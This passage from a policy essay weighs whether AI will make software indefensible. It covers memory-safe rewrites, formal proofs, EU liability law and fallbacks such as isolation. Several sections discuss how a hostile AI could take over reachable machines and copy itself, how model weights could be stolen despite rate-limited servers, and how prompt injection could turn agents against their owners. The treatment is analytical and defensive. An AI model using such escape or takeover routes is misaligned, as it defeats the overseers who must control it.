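$$\$3{,}000 + 0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 = \$27{,}000$$

The savings reach $2 billion only if the code has roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines. That seems high for old libraries, because flaws become less common as code ages. Dividing by Google's factors of 3.4 and 7.4 would cut the savings to between $270 million and $590 million, which is still more than the project would cost. But a single flaw in a popular library can harm thousands of organizations, so $4.8 million may be far too low.

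According to the proposal itself, attackers would move to other kinds of flaws, tests might miss differences between the old and new versions, and many organizations would be slow to install the result. IFP was still looking for people to build the project, and there is no sign that anyone has funded it. Existing grants are much smaller. Weber-Mendez and Gran's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) announces $100,000 for a group that writes memory-safe replacements for basic internet software.

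Even so, some of the work is getting done:

- The same group's memory-safe version of sudo, the Linux command that gives users administrator powers, has become a default.
- Google used AI to replace giflib, an image library in C, with a Rust version that runs as fast. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the translation still needed human oversight. (Differential fuzzing means giving both versions the same generated inputs and looking for differences.)
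- In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), GitHub describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that it couldn't have afforded before AI agents.
- AI agents moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from 535,000 lines of another language to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

Together, the last two projects are a little over 1% of the size of IFP's target, and neither is the kind of neglected library IFP has in mind. They are better evidence about the cost of a rewrite than about its effect on security.

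A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes. Botmonster Tech reports that Ubuntu's Rust versions of basic Linux commands drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors, which Rust is designed to prevent.

DARPA's *TRACTOR* program aims to automatically translate C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes one tool for doing this. It uses a language model because no conventional translator can yet turn every C program into safe Rust.

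### Paying for proofs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for tools to prove properties other than memory safety. It started its Safeguarded AI program in 2024, hoping that countries would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the program's thesis, published in May 2026, explains that timely agreement now looks less likely. AI has also improved faster than ARIA expected. The agency therefore canceled £18 million of planned work on training AI models and put the money into verification tools.

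Current proof assistants were designed for people working on one proof at a time, whereas ARIA wants a shared database in which many AI agents can work in parallel. An agent could have the database store a claim only if there is a proof of it, and the database would record failed attempts. Other tools would help people review the specifications, for instance by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows.

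Cybersecurity is the first application. Later ones might include power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, and ARIA wants each to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once widely used. In May the tools were fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The program ends in 2027, so its main results are still to come.

Funders have good reason to spend more on formal methods. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but a hospital or a water company may have nobody who can decide what to prove. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) says formal specifications remain uncommon partly because many practitioners find them hard to write. Funders could train specialists in many countries and send them to organizations that lack them, build libraries of reusable specifications, and pay people who find bugs in proof checkers.

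Paying for computing time so that AI can write verified replacements for popular software would probably achieve less. Much of what an old program has to do is recorded only in emails, bug reports and its users' habits. An AI that hasn't seen these could prove that the new program meets the wrong specification.

### Who pays for insecure software?

Many of these remedies are old. In 1972 a report on computer security recommended designing security in from the start and warned that adding it later was unlikely to work. Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency until January 2025, argues that the real problem is software quality. Makers compete on features and speed, while their customers bear most of the cost of break-ins. Aspen Digital quotes a similar complaint Schneier made in 2003, that "there are no real consequences for having bad security".

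Suppose a company could spend $1 million to remove a group of flaws that would otherwise cost its customers $10 million and the company itself $200,000. The repair is worthwhile overall, but the company would lose $800,000 by making it. If the law made the company pay even a fifth of its customers' losses, leaving the flaws in would cost it $2.2 million, so it would fix them.

Liability is harder to apply than this example suggests. Somebody has to show which flaw caused the loss, and whether to blame the maker or a customer who never installed the patch. Making companies pay for every flaw could ruin small firms, since nobody yet knows how to write large programs without flaws. The usual answer is to protect makers from liability if they follow specified good practices. The US government proposed this in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but no such law followed.

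The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, including in products that were already on sale. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

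The rest of the act applies from December 11, 2027. Makers will then have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Volunteers who give software away outside any business are exempt.

The reporting duty would have done little against the PaperCut campaign, which used flaws that the company had already announced. It should help more when a maker would rather keep a flaw quiet. The rule about known vulnerabilities could become much stricter as AI improves, because an easy search can turn hundreds of unknown flaws into known ones. But the act doesn't require proofs or memory-safe languages, so a company can comply and still sell software that a much better attacker could break.

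A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation without proving negligence if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. A missing security update can count as a defect. Only individuals can claim, so if attackers shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a case under the directive but the hospital wouldn't.

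### When the safer way is also faster

Incentives matter less when secure software is cheaper to make, and for Android's new code it seems to be. Vander Stoep reports that changes to Rust code spend about 25% less time in review than similar changes to C++ code. Developers also withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Rust can save memory too. It let Google run the code for one kind of short-range radio inside an existing process instead of isolating it in its own, saving several megabytes.

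Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, so the result is fairly convincing, although Google has promoted Rust for years and developers may choose Rust for different kinds of work. The result is close to what jbash asked for, which was safe code that costs less than unsafe code by next quarter.

Most security measures aren't like this. As Vander Stoep says, they have usually meant extra procedures, slower programs or delayed features. They can also break things people rely on. In October 2025, a bug in Ubuntu's Rust version of `date`, a command for reading dates and times, stopped some computers from automatically checking for updates, including security updates.

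Customers sometimes rely on a program's insecure behavior. Attackers had long hidden malicious code in macros, the small programs inside Office documents. In 2022 Microsoft started blocking macros in files from the internet, paused after customers complained, and resumed a few weeks later. Many businesses relied on macros for their daily work, and some had to change how they shared files.

### Asking less of software

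The macro block raised security by reducing what Office does for its users. In the definition of maximum achievable security, this changes the function F instead of looking for a better implementation of the same F. Removing a feature shouldn't make the best possible program easier to break, because a builder could take the best program for the longer list of features and switch that one off. (The exception is a feature that is itself a defense, such as automatic updates.)

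The owner of the mail server could accept only plain text, drop attachments, and make people who forget their passwords come to the office with identification. The server would then have far less code to attack and a much shorter specification to prove, but these restrictions would annoy nearly everyone who used it.

Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced for iPhones in 2022, is a milder version of this trade. It blocks link previews, video calls from strangers and most kinds of message attachments. It also turns off just-in-time compilation in the browser, so some websites run slowly or don't work properly. Apple recommends it only for the few people who might be targets of sophisticated spyware.

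Journalists and dissidents who fear government spyware have good reason to give up features for security, and so do armies, power stations and the parts of a bank that move money. A break-in could harm them far more than the missing features would, and they can often train their staff to work without those features. Most people who buy a phone would refuse, because they would notice the missing features every day but not the break-ins they had avoided. A company that simplified its products anyway would probably lose these customers to competitors, unless a law or a common standard made those competitors do the same.

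But people can often make the trade for one task and keep their other software as it is. Some banks give customers a small device with a screen and a few buttons. It shows the amount and recipient of a payment and produces a code to approve it. An attacker who controls the customer's laptop still can't send money elsewhere unless the customer approves the wrong details on the device. The device is simple enough that fully proving its software correct is a realistic goal. The customer has to carry it and check the details before approving each payment.

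## What would follow if the attacker always won

The bank's payment device works because an attacker who controls the customer's laptop can't reach the device. If attackers always won, they could break any system they reached, so people could rely only on systems kept out of attackers' reach.

People who expect attackers to win may mean one of three things. In the permanent version, no useful software can resist the best attacker, whatever the defender does. This is the attacker-always-wins scenario in the strict sense. In the stronger-AI version, the side with the better AI wins, so a defender who stays ahead is safe. In the temporary version, attackers win for some years, until people have repaired or replaced the software they depend on. Maximum achievable security is low only in the permanent version. In the other two, secure programs may exist, but defenders can't find them yet or haven't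 installed them.

### Telling the versions apart

Suppose a defender has this year's best AI model write a new mail server and prove it secure. Attackers with large budgets then try to break in, using models of different ages.

| Version | Last year's model | The same model | Next year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Breaks in, if it is capable enough | Breaks in | Breaks in |
| Stronger AI wins | Fails | Could go either way | Breaks in |
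| Temporary | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If last year's model breaks in, being ahead didn't protect the defender. If next year's model and later ones also fail to break in, the temporary version looks right. Because the proof covers every message an attacker could send, the test would mostly check the proof's assumptions, such as those about the hardware.

The server has to be new. All of these models, in every version, would break into an old server with known vulnerabilities, so campaigns like the one against PaperCut can't settle the question.

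*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, proposes a similar measurement for AI systems, which attackers can fool with specially designed inputs. Researchers would track whether models' resistance to these attacks improves as fast as their abilities as the models grow. The group guessed there was a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem, and a 45% chance that the solution would come only after AI had transformed the world. These guesses provide little evidence about mail servers, because they concern AI systems, which nobody can specify precisely.

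### A few years with less software

The economist Robin Hanson describes the temporary version in *The Coming Hackastrophe*. People have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but most developers were in too much of a hurry to do it. Their programs survived because finding the holes took skilled people a lot of work. Hanson expects AI to end this protection within a few years, and he expects rewriting the software to take a few years more. In the meantime, criminals could easily hack most programs. Companies and app stores would respond by offering fewer programs with fewer features.

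Hanson expects a slow recovery partly because there isn't much secure software for AI to learn from. That now seems less important, since the AI that proved the 123 libraries safe from crashes didn't need a large collection of similar proofs, because a checker flagged every error it made. Installing new software on old machines still looks slow, and Hanson admits not knowing how vulnerable electricity, traffic lights and payment systems are.

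In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had earlier predicted attack tools that would find new flaws while in contact with their target. They thought today's software wouldn't survive such tools, but saw one benefit. Small software projects neglect security because attackers prefer bigger targets, and by the time a project is big, it has the resources to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. If attackers could attack every project, insecure ones would fail early and secure ones would replace them.

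That is a painful way to improve, and it may not work. If attackers destroyed too much software at once, the economy could suffer badly before the replacements were ready. Peterson and colleagues also fear that people would respond to a disaster by spending even more on familiar measures that can't work, because those count as best practice and the alternatives look experimental.

### Could anyone keep an AI model from thieves?

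If the attacker's advantage were permanent, the consequences would be much larger, though some that people expect would not follow. One consequence would be that nobody could protect the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

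| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security, restricted ways to use the weights |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
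| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Eight layers, a completely isolated network |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible. It had interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Even if all software is breakable, a thief still has to get an AI model's weights out of the data center. The think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and they are hard to smuggle out unnoticed.

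Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and a server running it sends customers 40 kilobytes of text a second. A simple circuit with no software could cap the server's output at that rate. A thief with complete control of the server would need about 290 days to send out the weights, and customers would complain long before that. But a thief who controlled a thousand servers could send a different part from each and finish in about seven hours. The cap therefore works well for a model that runs on a few machines in a guarded building, and badly for a popular product. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would hinder legitimate users.

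In the permanent version, attackers are therefore likely to steal the weights of models that serve the public, but a company could still protect a model it kept isolated. Isolation wouldn't protect the ideas behind the model, which an engineer can remember and take elsewhere. And if customers can use the model, a competitor can train another model on its answers without breaking into anything.

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the US government spend two or three years developing the means to reach SL5. The goal is "optionality", which means having the tools ready in case a model becomes important enough to need them. The proposal includes:

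- tools for proving software correct and for rewriting insecure code
- tamper-resistant hardware
- background checks on staff
- government-owned data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The plan's spending on proofs and rewriting pays off only if software is at least partly defensible, whereas guards, vetted staff and isolated buildings would help even if it isn't. Nevo also argues that companies won't carry out such a plan on their own, partly because any company that spent heavily on security would fall behind its competitors.

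A task force of AI companies, officials and engineers is working toward the same goal. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that the task force aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years.

### Money, records and treaties

If attackers can break into any bank's computers, they can change the balances, but money could still work. A bank could print its accounts every night, or write them to disks that nobody can alter afterwards. Two banks could compare their records of the day's payments before making them final. An attacker would then have to alter the paper as well, or corrupt both banks' records in exactly the same way. With these checks, a payment that now takes seconds might take a day.

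Cryptocurrency would probably do worse, because no bank can reverse a payment. The signatures might still be sound, since breaking software wouldn't necessarily break the cryptography, but attackers could steal the keys that produce them from phones and computers. Hanson suggests that cryptocurrency could become more attractive if false sales overwhelmed the credit card companies, but that seems wrong if attackers can also empty people's digital wallets.

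A hospital can restore an altered medical record from a backup copy, but it can't make a published record private again. If the attacker's advantage were permanent, people would have to keep private records off connected machines or assume that others would eventually read them.

Arms control is a mixed case. Countries can verify many nuclear activities with satellites and human inspectors, because the facilities are large. Each country can use its own equipment, so a cheater would have to deceive all of them. Peterson and colleagues were thinking instead of weapons that somebody could make in a small laboratory, such as engineered germs. Detecting these could require monitoring almost as intrusive as a surveillance state's. They suggested an automatic network that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something everyone has agreed to forbid.

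ThinThread, a monitoring system at the US National Security Agency, was an early attempt at something similar. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The program ended shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections.

If the attacker's advantage were permanent, a treaty that depended on such a network would fail. A cheater could blind the sensors, a rival could fake a violation, and nobody could check the raw data, because the system is designed to hide it. Countries would have to either let inspectors see more or verify less.

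### What a hostile AI could take over

If attackers always won and this never changed, a capable enough hostile AI could, almost by definition, take over any machine it could reach. Peterson and colleagues expect knowledge of how to build highly capable AI to spread quickly, so locking up the first one wouldn't help for long. After that, the only restraints on these AIs would be rules enforced by other computers, and those rules are no stronger than the software that enforces them.

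The AI's control might not last, though, because people could cut the power, wipe the machines or disconnect them. This would be hard if hospitals and power stations depended on the same machines, or if the AI had copied itself to thousands of places. How much an AI could seize therefore depends heavily on how many systems people have connected, and on whether they can manage without them for a while.

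The AI would also have competitors. Once it had taken over a server, it could secure the server no better than the original owner could, so another attacker could take it.

### The attacker runs on software too

The same goes for human attackers, whose tools and AI agents are also breakable software. Even a weaker opponent may be able to break them. Researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent to play against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent's training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games by exploiting KataGo's blind spots. It still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions. This is evidence against the stronger-AI version, at least for contests where the AIs themselves are the targets.

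*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that attackers can turn defensive AI agents against their owners by hiding instructions in text the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. Defenders could try the same technique on attacking agents, which have to read files on the machines they break into.

If everyone could successfully attack everyone else, countries might hold back for fear of retaliation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that they would mostly limit themselves to spying and narrow sabotage, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program. But it describes this balance as unstable. Many groups can carry out a cyberattack, whereas only a few countries have nuclear weapons, and it's often harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack than where a missile came from.

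Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a first strike is tempting when the other side could do little to retaliate. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, partly because submarines are hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each side's fear of the other could have been enough to start a war.

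Cyberweapons have an advantage here, because no hacker can erase a disk in a safe. A country could keep its attack tools and the weights of its best AI on such a disk. But running that AI takes a data center, which an enemy could disable by hacking or bombing it. A country that relied on a few big data centers to strike back would be like one whose submarines were easy to track. To deter attacks, it would need spare computers that it kept disconnected.

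The temptation to strike first may be stronger in milder versions of this scenario. If there will always be another vulnerability, an attacker loses little by waiting. If defenders are catching up, exploits lose their value over time, so whoever holds them has a reason to use them soon. If the side with the better AI always wins, the leader may want to strike before it loses its lead, and its rivals before that lead grows.

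Countries or AI systems could agree not to attack each other. FAR.AI's researchers imagine AIs that modify themselves so that they provably can't attack anyone else who has signed the agreement, but note that this might be hard to verify. In the permanent version, nobody could verify it remotely, because a hacked computer can report anything. Alternatively, one AI could get far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others. This would work only if better AI protects its owner, and it would give that owner an alarming amount of power.

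### Fallbacks and their costs

People can limit what an attacker reaches, or how long the damage lasts, without making any software secure.

The simplest fallback is to disconnect. A reader of Hanson's post reported that their company was planning for all its internet-connected PCs to be down for months, and was setting some machines aside offline. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that the industrial software in power grids, refineries and chemical plants tends to be old, which makes these places good candidates for disconnection. Someone can still carry an infected device inside. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

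Isolation is also inconvenient. At SL5, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. According to a list of *open questions* about the draft SL5 standard, companies may be unable to train one model across several data centers if people have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media.

A one-way link is a compromise between connecting a system and isolating it. A power station can send its readings through an optical fiber with a transmitter only at the station's end and a receiver only at the other. Engineers elsewhere can watch the readings, but no message can travel back, so they can't repair anything remotely or request a lost reading again. Somebody has to bring software updates by hand. To protect secrets, the link should point the other way, so that data can enter the building but not leave.

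Manual operation works even if every computer fails. A water company can keep valves that people can turn by hand and pay staff to practice using them. This takes more workers than an automated plant needs, and most of the time the extra workers seem unnecessary. Some jobs, such as balancing a modern power grid or clearing millions of card payments, may be too fast or too large for people to take over completely.

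Diverse systems make it less likely that one flaw brings down everything. A dam could run three independently written programs and act only when two agree. If breaking each program costs an attacker $100,000, breaking the two needed to control the dam costs $200,000. The owner pays for three programs but only doubles the attacker's costs, which is a poor return against a rich attacker. Diversity makes more sense across a whole country, where running different software at different dams could stop one exploit from shutting them all down at once.

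Defenders who rely on fast recovery accept that attackers will get in. Suppose a server reloads its software from a read-only copy every hour. If a break-in takes 50 minutes, the attacker controls the server for at most 10 minutes of each hour. If it takes one minute, the attacker can have control for up to 59. Recovery also can't undo physical damage quickly. Peterson and colleagues warn that a cyberattack on the US electric grid could cause damage that takes months or years to repair, so utilities would need to store expensive spare equipment.

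Governments and companies could also limit who may use the strongest AI models. This helps most in the stronger-AI version, since the defenders could have the better AI. In the permanent version the limits may not last, because somebody could steal the weights. They also exclude some of the people who would find and fix flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to give defenders the advantage as an open question. Another reader of Hanson's post objected that foreign models were too close behind for such limits to justify the harm to American security research.

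### Surveillance or many watchers?

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes in unprecedented ways. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use one, whatever the punishment. To prevent this, governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, and countries would have to cooperate far more reliably than they do now.

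Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Indefensible software might not cause that much harm. Peterson and colleagues cite estimates from the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the US grid could do up to $1 trillion in damage, around 1% of the world's yearly output. Repeated attacks or a hostile AI could do much more, but people can disconnect computers far more easily than they can rid the world of glass and metal.

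Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventing every attempt might take. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. But it could help despots stay in power, and a bad world government might be impossible to replace. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but says that a general ability to prevent such disasters would require it.

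The Panopticon would run on software, so a capable attacker could blind the permanent version, fake its recordings or use it to spy on everyone. Bostrom also considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but an attacker could switch it on. The Panopticon could still catch many ordinary people building bombs, since most of them aren't expert hackers. It would be much less useful against a hostile AI, because it relies on tags that people wear.

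Peterson, Miller and Duettmann want many AIs that serve different people and keep each other in check, much as institutions do now, so that no one is in charge of everything. For dangerous physical technologies, they describe a network of automatic monitors that also watch each other and stop any that malfunction. They think the design should be open to public inspection and countries should switch the network on together.

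They call today's software foundations "insecurable", but they don't believe all software is hopeless. In their view, researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, including the capabilities that CHERI builds into processors. The obstacle is the multi-trillion-dollar industry already built on other foundations. They hope for a "genetic takeover", in which secure systems grow up alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes.

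Both approaches therefore need defensible software, though the dependence is more obvious in the decentralized one. If software is only partly defensible, decentralization helps because an attacker must subvert many watchers instead of one central system. That advantage disappears if all the watchers run the same code.

Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge a problem that secure software wouldn't solve, and they "see no simple answer" to it. One country might finish its defensive network early and attack before the others were ready. Fear of this could lead a country that doesn't want war to strike first.

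### What secure software would leave

Suppose the opposite, that all important software is secure. RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights. Roughly 8 of them exploit software flaws that would no longer exist. About 5 more would become harder, such as planting backdoors or exploiting a badly configured system. The other 25 or so would hardly change. They include bribery, extortion, stolen passwords, getting a spy hired, wiretaps and armed break-ins.

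Secure software wouldn't reduce the danger in proportion to the number of attack methods it eliminated. One person with a software exploit can attack thousands of strangers from another country, as the PaperCut campaign came close to showing. Someone who bribes employees has to find a willing one at each target and risks arrest every time. Secure software would remove most of the danger from cheap, remote attacks on many targets at once, which are the main threat to hospitals, schools and small companies. It would do much less to protect an organization with a secret that a powerful state badly wants. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and RAND warns that strong defenses against one type of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

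Persuasion is the most worrying exception, because AI can write convincing messages to millions of people. Better design can help here too. If the mail server replaced passwords with passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that stay on the user's device, users would have no password to type into a fake website. If two people must approve any copying of weights, a thief has to bribe or fool both. But if the people authorized to approve a request are convinced that they should, secure software will carry out their instructions.

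Proofs could also stop some attacks that start with deception. An attacker can offer an overworked volunteer a helpful-looking patch with a hidden flaw. According to research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defenses catch only around 62% of such patches. A proof checker would reject any patch that broke the specification, however trustworthy its author seemed.

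If software were secure, a hostile AI might lose even more than human spies would. It starts out inside a computer, so software flaws are its most direct way to get anywhere else. Without them, it would have to persuade or pay people to act for it, or misuse access they had already given it. Those routes are slower and leave more witnesses, but they could be enough if people had put the AI in charge of a great deal.

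### Security or fallbacks?

People have to invest without knowing for certain how defensible software is. Fallbacks for water, power and food make sense whether or not software is defensible, because they also help against insiders, accidents and a few bad years of hacking. Taking every phone and shop offline would be a very expensive mistake if software turned out to be defensible.

| | If software is defensible | If software is indefensible |
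|---|---|---|
| Invest in security | Most remote break-ins stop, but bribery, persuasion and force remain | Attacks take longer and cost more, but capable attackers still get into everything they can reach |
| Invest in fallbacks | Essential services survive the transition, but people give up speed and convenience that they could have kept | Essential services keep running, with more staff and fewer features, but connected machines can't keep secrets |
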